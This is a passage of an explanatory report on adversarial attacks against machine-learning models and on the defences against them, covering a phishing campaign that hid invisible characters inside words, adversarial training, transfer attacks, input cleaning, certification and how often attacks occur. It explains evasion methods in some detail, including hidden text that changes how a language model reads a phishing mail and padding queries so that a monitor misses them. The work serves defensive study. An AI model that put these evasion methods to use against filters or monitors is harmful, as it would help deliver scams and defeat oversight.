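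Microsoft said that other layers of its filter flagged more than 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. These layers included checks on the reputation of senders, servers and links, checks on the sender's identity, and spam classifiers. The filter can also convert a message to an image and extract the text from it, which produces the same words that the recipient sees.

If the 99% held on the peak day, those layers missed fewer than 23,700 of the 2.37 million messages. Fewer may have reached an inbox, because a detector for the invisible characters themselves could have caught some of those the layers missed. The characters can't have helped a message that the filter flagged anyway, so they helped fewer than one message in a hundred get past it. Microsoft does not say how many of the messages would have got through with normal spelling, so the true share could be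 smaller.

TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concludes that the evasion failed. That is fair for Microsoft's filter, if the company's figure is right. But the sender may still have made money, because even a few thousand delivered messages a day might be profitable when sending is cheap, and the same mail may have gone to people with weaker filters.

The characters are also strong evidence of manipulation, because ordinary mail almost never contains them. Microsoft's first detector raised false alarms on a few legitimate messages, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which computers store using the same characters. With those emoji excluded, most of the remaining matches outside the campaign came from security systems and from researchers testing the technique. ActiveCampaign says that it too treats heavy use of invisible characters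 as suspicious, and that its checks classify such messages the same way as normally spelled ones, but millions of them evidently still passed those checks.

*Too salty to handle*, a Cisco Talos study of email from March 2024 to July 2025, found irrelevant hidden words in many kinds of phishing email. In one English message, hidden French words misled the language detector in Microsoft's filter. In another test, adding a little hidden text to a phishing message changed how GPT-4o mini, a small language model, interpreted it, from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting. Hidden content was much more common in spam than in legitimate mail, but newsletters also hide parts of their layout to display properly on both phones and computers, so a filter that blocked everything with hidden content would stop a good deal of wanted mail.

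### One model or several layers

A layered filter can withstand an attack that badly damages one of its models. Suppose a message must get past three independent checks. A text model misses 20% of phishing messages, a sender check misses 5% and a link check misses 20%. The share that gets past all three is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.2%.

If invisible characters raise the text model's miss rate from 20% to 80%, the share of phishing that gets through the whole filter rises from 0.2% to 0.8%. That is four times as much, but the filter still stops more than 99% of phishing. A website that used only the text model would miss 80% of it.

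Multiplying the checks' failure rates works only if the checks fail independently, and similar models tend to fail on the same inputs. In tests by Jian and colleagues, rewrites tuned to get past GPT-5.5 did so 76.6% of the time in a sample of 1,000. The same rewrites got past Gemini 3.1 Pro 55.4% of the time, although they weren't tuned against it. Using both models would have cut the attack's success to 55.4% or less, a much smaller improvement than Microsoft reports. An attacker who tuned the rewrites against both models at once would probably do better.

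Mail filters gain more from each layer because the layers check different things. Splitting the word "funding" doesn't change the reputation of the sending domain or the page that the link opens, so an attacker has to deal with those separately. This attacker tried to do so by using a respected marketing platform and a constant supply of new domains, but about 92% of the messages still came from one small block of network addresses.

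Tests of a component can also mislead people about the product that uses it. In 2023 Google replaced the part of Gmail's spam classifier that turns text into numbers with RETVec, which it had designed to cope with look-alike and invisible characters. Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) reports that this raised the spam detection rate by 38% and lowered the rate of wrongly flagged mail by 19.4%. In laboratory tests in *RETVec* (2023), however, one published attack cut the accuracy of news classifiers that used the same component from 91–94% to 24–34%. That attack could query its target freely while searching for edits that worked, which is much harder to do against Gmail.

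If Google's 38% is a relative increase in the share of spam caught, the old classifier can't have caught more than about 72% of spam, since 72% × 1.38 is 99%. That would be a very low rate for Gmail as a whole, so the 38% presumably describes one layer among several, or only the spam that reached that classifier.

The image-moderation results also come from testing a single layer. A small website that relies only on OpenAI's free service would suffer the full loss that Alecci and colleagues measured. A large platform can add other classifiers and human review, as they recommend, and its loss would then depend on how often those also fail. Amazon's 44% and Microsoft's 1% come from different attacks on different kinds of content, and Microsoft was measuring its own product, so the gap between them does not show the value of layering. A fair comparison would send the same messages, with and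 without the alteration, to one model and to the complete filter.

Social platforms also have less additional evidence to check than mail filters do. A scam email usually needs a link or a reply address that a filter can check, but an insult or a pornographic picture has its effect as soon as someone sees it. The 5,002 Chinese posts were found through user reports, so people had already seen them.

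## What defences recover and what they cost

Most research on defences concerns adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss L on the training pictures as small as possible. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that make it as small as possible after the worst permitted change to each picture:

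min_θ E[ max_{|δᵢ| ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, δ is the perturbation, and E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's, so researchers call this a min-max problem.

In each training step, the program runs PGD against the current parameters to find a harmful perturbation for each picture in a batch. It then keeps the perturbations fixed and updates the parameters as in ordinary training, but on the altered pictures. The labels stay correct, so a picture of a panda altered to be classified as a gibbon is still labelled "panda". For the next batch, the program computes new perturbations against the updated parameters.

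PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so a low loss at the end of training does not prove the model is robust. Ten PGD steps also add ten gradient calculations to the one in ordinary training, so each training step takes about eleven times as much computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes this extra computation as a reason the method is hard to scale up. For language models, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a version with fewer PGD steps that cuts computing time by 25% to 33% on tasks that include sentiment classification and safety filtering.

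### The best scores so far

As of April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 was 73.71%, against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. An undefended network in the same ranking scores zero, and a network trained with PGD in 2018 scores 44.04%. The newest entries date from 2024, so the ranking may lag behind current research.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench as of July 2026 classifies 78.80% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 62.12% under AutoAttack at the smaller budget of 4/255. The second figure may be slightly too high. The model uses MeanSparse, an addition to an already trained network that removes small variations in its internal values. Where MeanSparse flattens a value, the gradient is zero, so a standard attack has no direction to follow. An attack adapted to MeanSparse calculates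 the gradient through a smooth approximation instead. It lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with MeanSparse to 73.10%, from 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked the network first. A similar network in RobustBench's ranking for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny pictures, fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

Much of the progress since 2018 came from using more training pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000, and the leading model used another 300 million made by an image generator. Two entries from the same 2024 paper give an idea of how much this helps. A network trained with 20 million synthetic pictures reached 67.73% robust accuracy, while a slightly deeper network trained without them reached 57.09% and also did worse on unaltered pictures.

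### The comparison that papers leave out

Papers on adversarial training usually report a defended model's accuracy with and without an attack. They rarely include the same network's accuracy with ordinary training. So if a defended model gets 84% of unaltered pictures right, a reader can't tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10.

Bunzel calculated this for 186 defended models on RobustBench. The table gives averages for four tests. The second test limits the total change to a picture (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its pixel values) instead of the change to each value.

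| Test | Defended models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points below the same or a similar network | Points below the same network only | Points below the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total change 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
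| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The average accuracy gap between defended models and ordinary ones of matching architecture runs from 3.5 to 17.5 points, but the upper end looks inflated. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact network and used a related one. The leading CIFAR-100 model gets 75.13% right, and its stated gap of 20.21 points implies 95.34% for its ordinary counterpart. Bunzel gives exactly that figure for the related network on CIFAR-10, a much easier test. Another large network of the same family gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The range for exact matches, 4.0 to 14.0 points, is more reliable, although the 14.0 comes from only ten models.

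Extra training pictures also make the accuracy lost to defences look too small. About a quarter of the defended CIFAR models trained on such pictures, while the ordinary networks they are matched with generally did not. The same pictures might have made the ordinary networks more accurate too.

Bunzel doesn't accuse anyone of hiding the cost. Specialists in robustness compare their models with earlier robust models, often use networks that other researchers don't, and would have to decide whether the ordinary network should get the extra data as well. But the omission can change a practical decision. Let C be clean accuracy and R robust accuracy, with subscript 0 for the ordinary model and 1 for the defended one. The defended model makes fewer errors overall only if the share of inputs that attackers alter exceeds

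(C₀ − C₁) ÷ ((C₀ − C₁) + (R₁ − R₀)).

On CIFAR-10, the leading defended model gets 93.68% of unaltered pictures right, 1.1 percentage points less than the undefended network on RobustBench. If the undefended network fails on every attacked picture (R₀ = 0), the defended model gets more pictures right overall once attackers alter more than 1.5% of them. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.50% of unaltered pictures right, which raises the threshold to 7.3% if that model also fails on every attacked picture. For the average defended ImageNet model and its ordinary counterpart, the threshold is about 15%.

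The formula weights all errors equally. A moderation service may care more about a missed attack than about an ordinary mistake, which would lower the threshold. But few products are likely to have 15% of their inputs altered, and Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many threats don't justify the cost of a robust model.

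Some researchers are trying to reduce or remove the trade-off. One approach runs an ordinary network and a robust one together. A pair on RobustBench classifies 95.19% of unaltered pictures and 69.71% of attacked ones correctly, but it requires running two networks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, instead give each real label an extra "dummy" label for pictures that an attack has pushed away from it, then convert the dummy label back to the real one. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) introduced an attack aimed specifically at this design, so scores from standard attacks alone are not good evidence that the trade-off is gone.

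### Attacks that the training did not include

A model trained against one type of change can remain almost defenceless against another. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) measured this for an image classifier. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in per cent after three kinds of training, under no attack and under three attacks.

| Training | Hours | No attack | Small total change | Pixels moved slightly | Colours changed |
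|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against small total changes | 8.4 | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 44.9 |
| The same, with an extra regularisation term | 11.2 | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 65.5 |
| Against small total changes and moved pixels | 23.7 | 86.2 | 58.7 | 57.2 | 43.1 |

Training against both attacks raised accuracy on moved pixels from 2.1% to 57.2%, but it took almost three times as long and lowered accuracy against the original attack by 11 points. The regularisation term, which adds a penalty to the loss during training, offered a better trade-off here. It recovered most of the accuracy on moved pixels without training on that attack, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.8 points.

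In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) likewise found that models that scored well against strong attacks failed once the perturbation was shifted. A RobustBench score is therefore a poor guide to how a model will perform against an attacker who doesn't follow the benchmark's rules.

Adversarial training can lower robust accuracy when there are few training examples. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* proves this for a simple linear classifier and reports the same effect on real photographs, for attacks that target the information most useful for classification. But scarce data doesn't always lead to this result. In *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), which trains an attacker and a detector of machine-written text in turn, the detector reached 99.5% accuracy in the test with the fewest training examples, compared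 with 86.1% for a standard RoBERTa detector.

### When the attacker has a different model

The surrogate in a transfer attack may be a different kind of network from the target, trained on different pictures. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, tested whether adversarial training is still worthwhile in this situation. They trained 240 networks to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, or men from women. The networks differed in architecture, the search engine that supplied the pictures, class balance and training method. The researchers ran about 130,000 tests using 13 attacks.

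In one study of adversarial training, the best method against strong attacks generated new attacks during training and gradually increased their budget. When attacks had originally succeeded more than 60% of the time, this method often cut their success rate by more than 60% of its original value. However, adversarial training made the attack more successful in 20.53% of all assessments.

These failures are less serious than they sound, because nearly three quarters involved attacks that had originally worked less than 20% of the time. If an attack's success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the measure shows a 50% deterioration, although the model misclassifies only one more picture in a hundred. The few failures against the strongest attacks raised the success rate by an average of only 2.7% of its original value.

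Marchiori and colleagues also report that most failures occurred when the attacker's model differed from the target in both architecture and class balance. Those cases made up half of all the tests, so many failures would fall there anyway. Adjusted for the number of tests in each group, the rate at which training backfired was roughly 8% to 12% when the two networks had the same architecture and 24% to 27% when they didn't. Whether the pictures came from the same search engine made little difference. But transfer between different architectures is often weak to begin with, so a small increase is most likely to look like a large deterioration in these cases.

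Adversarial training had almost no effect on clean performance in this study, except for one method that lowered it by about 4%. This is compatible with Bunzel's larger gaps, because the task had only two classes and only 20% of the training pictures were altered, a much milder treatment than most RobustBench models get. The attacks were also easier to resist than AutoAttack, because the researchers built all the gradient-based ones on undefended networks. Even in the case they call "white-box", the attacker knew only an undefended version of the target.

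*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) applied the same approach to five detectors of manipulated faces, again with attacks built on the undefended versions. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the detectors misclassified at a budget of 9/255. The detectors were all trained on the same collection of faces, and the last two columns give results on a different collection.

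| Attacks included in training | Attack from the same detector type | Attack from another type | New faces, same type | New faces, another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, built on all five types | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The 1.1% is the best result in the table but the least realistic, because the detectors were tested on the same attacks they were trained on. When the researchers left one of the three attacks out of training and then tested on it, that attack succeeded 30% to 36% of the time. Building the training attacks on all five types of detector seems better for an operator who doesn't know which surrogate an attacker will use.

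None of the training methods in the table helped on new faces, which a company that deploys such a detector will encounter all the time. The attack success rate rose from 53.0% to 59.1%, but this is weak evidence that training made attacks more effective. The detectors were already unreliable on new faces, and Serrano and colleagues count every misclassified picture as a successful attack, including those a detector would have got wrong anyway. Guessing would give a success rate of 50%. Still, training clearly didn't give the protection that the first column suggests.

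### More time to reason

Companies can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which requires no retraining. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes supporting evidence from a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, in which more reasoning drove the success rates of several text attacks towards zero. More reasoning helped less against altered pictures, which fooled a vision version of OpenAI's o1 model 46% of the time at first and 39% with the most reasoning.

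McDonald and colleagues propose that reasoning helps mainly when attacked inputs resemble something in the model's training. If an attack has made the image encoder represent a bird as a swimmer, the language model reasons about a swimmer. They tested this with the same 200 pictures, which other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to mislead Google's Bard and GPT-4V. Models chose a label from a list, either directly or after writing their reasoning.

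FARE and Delta2 in the table are robust versions of LLaVA-1.5. FARE's encoder received some extra training on attacked pictures, while Delta2 was trained against attacks throughout. The last two columns, calculated from the published accuracies, give the share of a model's errors that disappeared when it reasoned before answering.

| Model | Unaltered, direct → reasoning | Attacked, direct → reasoning | Errors removed, unaltered | Errors removed, attacked |
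|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% | 41% | 10% |
| FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% | 25% | 22% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% | 14% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% | 24% | 6% |

The two largest models had to choose from 1,000 labels instead of 30, so their accuracies aren't comparable with the others'. But the pattern within each row supports the hypothesis. For the robust models, reasoning removed about the same share of errors on attacked pictures as on unaltered ones. For the other three, it removed a much smaller share on attacked pictures.

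McDonald and colleagues report a significant benefit on attacked pictures only for the robust models, but this result depends on their strict significance threshold of 1%. LLaVA-1.5's gain of 6.5 points and Qwen's gain would both have passed the more common threshold of 5%. FARE gained 9.5 points, which is only six more pictures than LLaVA out of 200. These results fit a smaller benefit for the non-robust models better than no benefit.

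Robust training mattered more than reasoning. Delta2 got 62.0% of the attacked pictures right without reasoning, while LLaVA-1.5 got 44.5% right with it. On unaltered pictures, LLaVA-1.5 was 9.5 points ahead of Delta2 when both used reasoning. By the formula above, if an operator faced only attacks of this kind, about 25% of pictures would have to be altered before Delta2 made fewer errors overall.

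In another experiment, the attacker had full access to the model and tried to make it misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. McDonald and colleagues added an instruction to rely on a written description of the object if the picture contradicted it, and repeated that description up to five times. This defence is a crude substitute for reasoning, and it makes the model process more text. At a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, it raised the number of PGD steps needed for a successful attack from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. The extra steps slow an attack but don't prevent it. In one of the successful attacks on Delta2, however, the perturbation had visibly turned a football into something like a cube, so a person might also have given the "wrong" answer.

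Reasoning takes extra time and computation on every input, attacked or not. In the test with labels, the models could write up to 500 tokens when they reasoned and 5 when they didn't. McDonald and colleagues also gave a model built for long reasoning thousands of tokens per picture, but its accuracy on attacked pictures rose significantly only after they made its encoder robust. They didn't retrain any of the leading commercial models this way, which only the companies that own them could do.

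### Cleaning the input

Cleaning the input works best when the attack relies on something the product doesn't need. Before the tokeniser splits the text, a program can delete zero-width characters and replace look-alikes with the letters they imitate. The word "father" with an invisible character inside it then becomes one familiar token again. This stops most of the invisible edits described earlier and takes almost no computing time.

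Removing invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters can damage text that needs them. Persian uses a zero-width character to control how letters join, text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English may need invisible characters that set the reading order, and a program that turned every Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one would damage ordinary Russian. Converting only words that mix alphabets avoids much of this harm. An attacker who knows about the cleaning can look for a character missing from the program's list, or go back to visible misspellings and synonyms. Turning the text into an image and reading it back, as Microsoft's mail filter can, does not depend on such a list, but it takes longer and introduces reading errors.

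Compressing or smoothing a picture removes some of the fine detail that a perturbation depends on. In Jia and colleagues' tests of commercial models, this gave only partial protection, and the attack still succeeded more than half of the time. An attacker who expects this defence can include it in the search for a perturbation, just as Athalye and colleagues included changes of angle for their printed turtle. The defence also removes detail from every picture, which matters if the system has to read small print or a distant sign.

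More elaborate cleaning methods add random noise, or use an optimisation loop to find a similar picture that a second model rates as more natural. RobustBench's documentation, as reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, cautions about both kinds of defence. A high score for either means little until someone has attacked the cleaning step and the model together.

### Detecting odd inputs

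A detector leaves the model as it is and flags suspicious inputs for rejection or human review. It can stop attacks that leave unusual traces, such as noise that cameras don't produce. An attacker who knows about the detector may need a larger perturbation or more attempts to fool both it and the model, but may still succeed.

False alarms are the main drawback of detection when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers have altered one in 1,000 uploads, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Out of a million uploads, it catches 950 attacks and flags 9,990 unaltered pictures, so 91% of its alarms are false. Detection is much more practical when the alteration hardly ever occurs in normal use, such as invisible characters inside English words. Parts of a product built for other purposes can also limit the damage without raising extra alarms, such as a mail filter's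 sender checks and perhaps a car's memory for signs.

### Guarantees and their limits

Certification is the only one of these defences that an informed attacker cannot get around within the stated budget, because it rests on a proof. The most accurate guarantees require special training and have come with a large loss of clean accuracy. The certified RobustBench model described earlier has a clean accuracy of 44.73%, 50 points below the undefended network in the same ranking.

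Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, works with much larger networks. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let σ be the typical size of the noise per pixel value and p the probability of the most common label, with p above one half. No perturbation can then change the result if its total size, measured as in the second row of Bunzel's table, is below

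r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and the classifier gives the same label to 99% of noisy copies, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. If only 80% of the copies agree, it covers changes up to 0.42.

These numbers are small for a large picture. Moving all 150,528 pixel values by 4/255, the ImageNet budget on RobustBench, gives a total change of

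√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1.

The program can only estimate p from the copies it tries. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence would be 0.99993, which guarantees a radius of only 1.9. A radius of 6.1 would require noise with σ = 1.6, which is more than the whole range from black to white, and a classifier could hardly recognise anything through that much noise.

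The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who makes a larger change, or a different kind of change such as putting a sticker on the object. The proof shows only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. If the classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog in the unaltered picture, smoothing can certify "dog" for every slightly altered version.

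## How often attackers exploit the weakness, and what the losses amount to

An attacker who can't see inside a commercial service often has to build a surrogate model and guess much of what goes into it. When Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tried to test the models of large technology companies in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, they didn't know which pictures a company had trained its model on, how many examples of each label it had used, or what type of network it had chosen. Many earlier experiments had avoided this problem by giving the attacker and the target the same training data.

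Wrong guesses matter because the gradient comes only from the surrogate. A perturbation that moves a picture across the surrogate's border between "cat" and "dog" makes the target misclassify it only if the target's border is in roughly the same place. The borders are less likely to match the more the two networks differ in design and training.

To measure the effect, Alecci and colleagues trained 72 networks on the three picture tasks that Marchiori and colleagues later reused, varying the architecture, picture source and class balance. Alecci's team ran almost 13,000 tests with seven optimised attacks and six simple edits, such as blurring. Most of the optimised attacks could make large changes to pixels, up to 30% of the brightness range.

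Even so, the optimised attacks almost failed when the surrogate and the target had different architectures. The best of them was TI-FGSM, a version of the fast gradient sign method designed for transfer. On the hardest task, telling men from women, it succeeded close to 100% of the time in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions. The simple edits, which need no surrogate, beat an optimised attack in 79, 81 and 101 of 336 comparisons on the three tasks, mostly where the architectures differed. They did so mainly because the optimised attacks were weak, as the edits generally did little damage. The most effective edit, a black square over part of the picture, was also the one that changed the picture most.

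Class imbalance in the training data can make an attack easier or harder, depending on which class the attacker wants to imitate. When the target model was trained on data with only 20% men, it was easy to make it mistake a man for a woman but very hard to do the reverse. Spam and forbidden pictures are usually much rarer than legitimate material, so if the same pattern holds there, attackers will find it easier to make forbidden material look legitimate, which is normally what they want.

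How well attacks transfer between models also depends on the task. They transferred poorly between networks that distinguished bikes from motorbikes almost perfectly, and much better on the harder task of distinguishing men from women. Serrano and colleagues found strong transfer on another hard task, detecting manipulated faces. PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time against the detector it was built on and 89.8% of the time against other types of detector. They note that such detectors rely on subtle traces in the picture that a perturbation easily disrupts. By contrast, in the follow-up to the 2023 study, Marchiori and colleagues found that in 24% of tests, two common attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time.

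Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that attackers with imperfect knowledge of their target succeed at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. Lack of access still makes attacks less reliable, but the 33% figure is out of date for at least some targets, since the August 2026 transfer attacks on five leading commercial models succeeded more than half of the time.

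### The case that the threat is overstated

The first of three case studies in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes four layers of defence that someone must get past to post a pornographic picture with a spam link on Facebook. The first three check whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether its activity looks like a spammer's, for example because it posts unusually fast. The fourth examines the content itself. A blocked attacker typically can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban, a test to prove the user is human, or no visible reaction. This removes much of the feedback that a query-based attack needs.

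The case study gives no catch rates, so it doesn't show how well the layers work. The layers also protect less well against a real person who posts one altered picture by hand from a normal account. Apruzzese and colleagues say that most violations reaching the last layer are small-scale ones like this, and that image and text classifiers are most useful there.

For the second case study, the researchers looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers checked these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial, after about 4,600 pages. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Some pages left out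 the name or the logo. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

None of the 100 pages looked like the product of a gradient attack, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't be certain. A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only pages about which the detector was uncertain. A successful gradient attack often makes a model confidently wrong, and a page that the detector had confidently classified as legitimate would never have reached the analysts. The study therefore shows that criminals use simple tricks but can't rule out that they also use other methods.

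The third case study is a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to fool seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fooled every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two experts, used the fewest queries but submitted their last attempt on day 42. That overstates their effort, because they were deliberately waiting to see what others did. A single person had finished on day 12 with 608 queries, and the team with almost 10,000 had probably automated the work. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack in queries, which leaves out the attackers' skill and time. The contest was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the detectors returned an exact probability for every page.

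Cost also explains why some security companies give the problem low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable signature, not computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritise this threat when so many more common attacks already get past detection.

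Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% reported tests on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five included experiments on a real system.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that reviewers let attack papers make assumptions they would never allow in a defence paper. Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital worker who opens a patient's file without permission and hides this from a monitoring model by making other requests as cover. When the attacker had the hospital's complete access records, the attack hid 77% of the forbidden requests and all of the cover requests. With 30% of the records, it hid 70% of the forbidden requests and 25% of the cover requests. But 30% of the records is about 24,700 requests a week, and a doctor who sees 20 patients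 a day would know of about 140. The attacker would also need a copy of the monitoring model, and anyone with that much access could probably avoid the monitoring.

They also point out that many attacks are easy to notice while they are under way. In their tests on small colour pictures, PGD needed about 7 queries on average to fool an ordinary network and the black-box Square Attack needed 63, with each query nearly identical to the last. They tried three simple detectors that stored the last 50 queries and flagged any new one that was too similar. The detectors stopped 51 to 94 of 100 attacks before the attacker succeeded, depending on the detector, the network and the attack.

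An attacker can avoid this by sending harmless pictures in between. With 35 rounds of harmless pictures between attempts, one detector still stopped 67% to 75% of attacks, but with longer gaps almost every attack succeeded. Attackers could also spread their queries over many accounts. Monitoring doesn't help against someone who prepares the attack on a surrogate model and sends the target a single picture, as in the 2026 tests of commercial models. An attacker who has the model's parameters can likewise work on a private copy, which the operator can't monitor.

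Few cases are known outside research, and most are not crimes. Eykholt and colleagues discuss four. In one, Kaspersky's researchers attacked their own company's malware detector. In another, security researchers found that Proofpoint's mail filter attached its scores to the emails it checked. They used those scores to train a surrogate model, which helped them get past one of the filter's models. Raff and colleagues add that the filter as a whole kept working because the researchers had not attacked its other parts. In a third, a badly configured server exposed the face-recognition company Clearview AI's code, which could have helped an attacker, but nobody is known to have used it that way.

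Only the fourth case was a crime. Fraudsters in China used photographs of other people and a deepfake app to pass a tax system's face check, and issued false invoices through a shell company. They used a modified phone to feed the pictures straight into the face check, bypassing the phone's camera. Raff and colleagues put the proceeds at $77 million. This isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because a deepfake good enough to pass for another person might well fool a human official too. Raff and colleagues think registration in person or a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust model.

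### What the low counts leave out

In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, held more than 1,600 reports. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it for "evasion" and found 2, and for "adversarial machine learning" and found 6. Those counts are more than four years old, so they are a poor guide to 2026. They would also have been low even if evasion had been common, because a spammer whose message gets through has no reason to report it, and the operator often doesn't know anything went wrong.

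Most operators may not be checking for attacks. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, interviewed 21 people who build machine-learning systems for companies. Almost none had tested a model against deliberate attacks or considered doing so before releasing it, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards. Several misunderstood how such attacks work. Responsibility was often unclear because security and machine-learning teams hardly talked to each other, and few defences were ready to use in a product. Mink and colleagues conclude that published reports may understate the number of attacks.

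Their sample probably gives a bleaker picture than the risk justifies. They recruited participants through a freelancing platform, and many worked on tasks such as forecasting sales or predicting property values. Few outsiders could alter those models' inputs or would gain from doing so, so it may be sensible to leave the models undefended. The interviews are better evidence that companies wouldn't notice an attack than that attacks are happening.

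Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to machine-learning systems at Microsoft with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they agree with the critics that tiny pixel changes are not a significant concern for such products, but they found unsophisticated attacks more likely and just as hard to defend against.

Many of the weaknesses Evtimov and colleagues found came from the way ordinary program code combined the outputs of several models. For example, when a model meant to reject invalid inputs failed to do so, the next model had to process something it was never designed for. If an attacker had chosen that input, the whole system could fail. Testing each model separately would not reveal this. The researchers also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the system. They therefore recommend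 that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs, much as a bank machine keeps a card after repeated wrong codes.

The reported frequency of attacks also depends on how they are counted. An incident database might record the 2026 phishing campaign with invisible characters as a single case, although it involved millions of messages. The criminals in that campaign used a simple change at large scale, and there is no sign that they computed a gradient. The critics are right that researchers have studied gradient-based attacks far more than criminals have used them. But evasion in general is not rare, since spammers and phishers attempt it every day.

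An operator can estimate how often attacks occur by checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. Raff and colleagues recommend doing this even where nobody expects an attack. If reviewers find no attacks among 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, the operator can be 95% confident that attackers alter fewer than 0.1% of all inputs. On a site with a million uploads a day, there could still be almost 1,000 attacks a day. Reviewers may miss a faint perturbation, but they can see that a picture has the wrong label.

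### What a 5% success rate costs

The expected harm from an attack is

harm = attempts × success rate × average cost per failure.

The average cost per failure depends mostly on what happens after the model makes a mistake. The model may control a machine directly, filter what other people see, or advise a person who can ignore it. The table applies the same 5% success rate to an example of each. All the inputs are invented to show how the calculation works.

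| Role | Attempts | Failures | Failures that do damage | Damage each time | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising: a dashboard shows a stop sign that isn't there | 10,000 passing cars | 500 | 1 in 100,000 | $20,000 | $100 |
| Gatekeeping: a filter delivers a scam email | 1,000,000 emails | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Controlling: a car brakes for a stop sign that isn't there | 10,000 passing cars | 500 | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |

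The two road examples use the same poster, traffic and success rate, and differ only in whether a driver decides what to do about the sign. In this example, that difference changes the expected harm by a factor of 100. Each scam email attempt costs the public half a cent on average, but the harm adds up because the sender can make a million attempts for very little money. Averages in dollars also hide the worst outcome, since a car that brakes without reason on a motorway can kill someone.

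A model's advice is harmless only when the person using it has another source of information. A driver can look at the road, but someone reading a machine translation usually can't read the original, so they won't notice if it turns a threat into a friendly greeting. Even when a model is officially only advisory, its verdicts can become final in practice if staff are too busy to check them.

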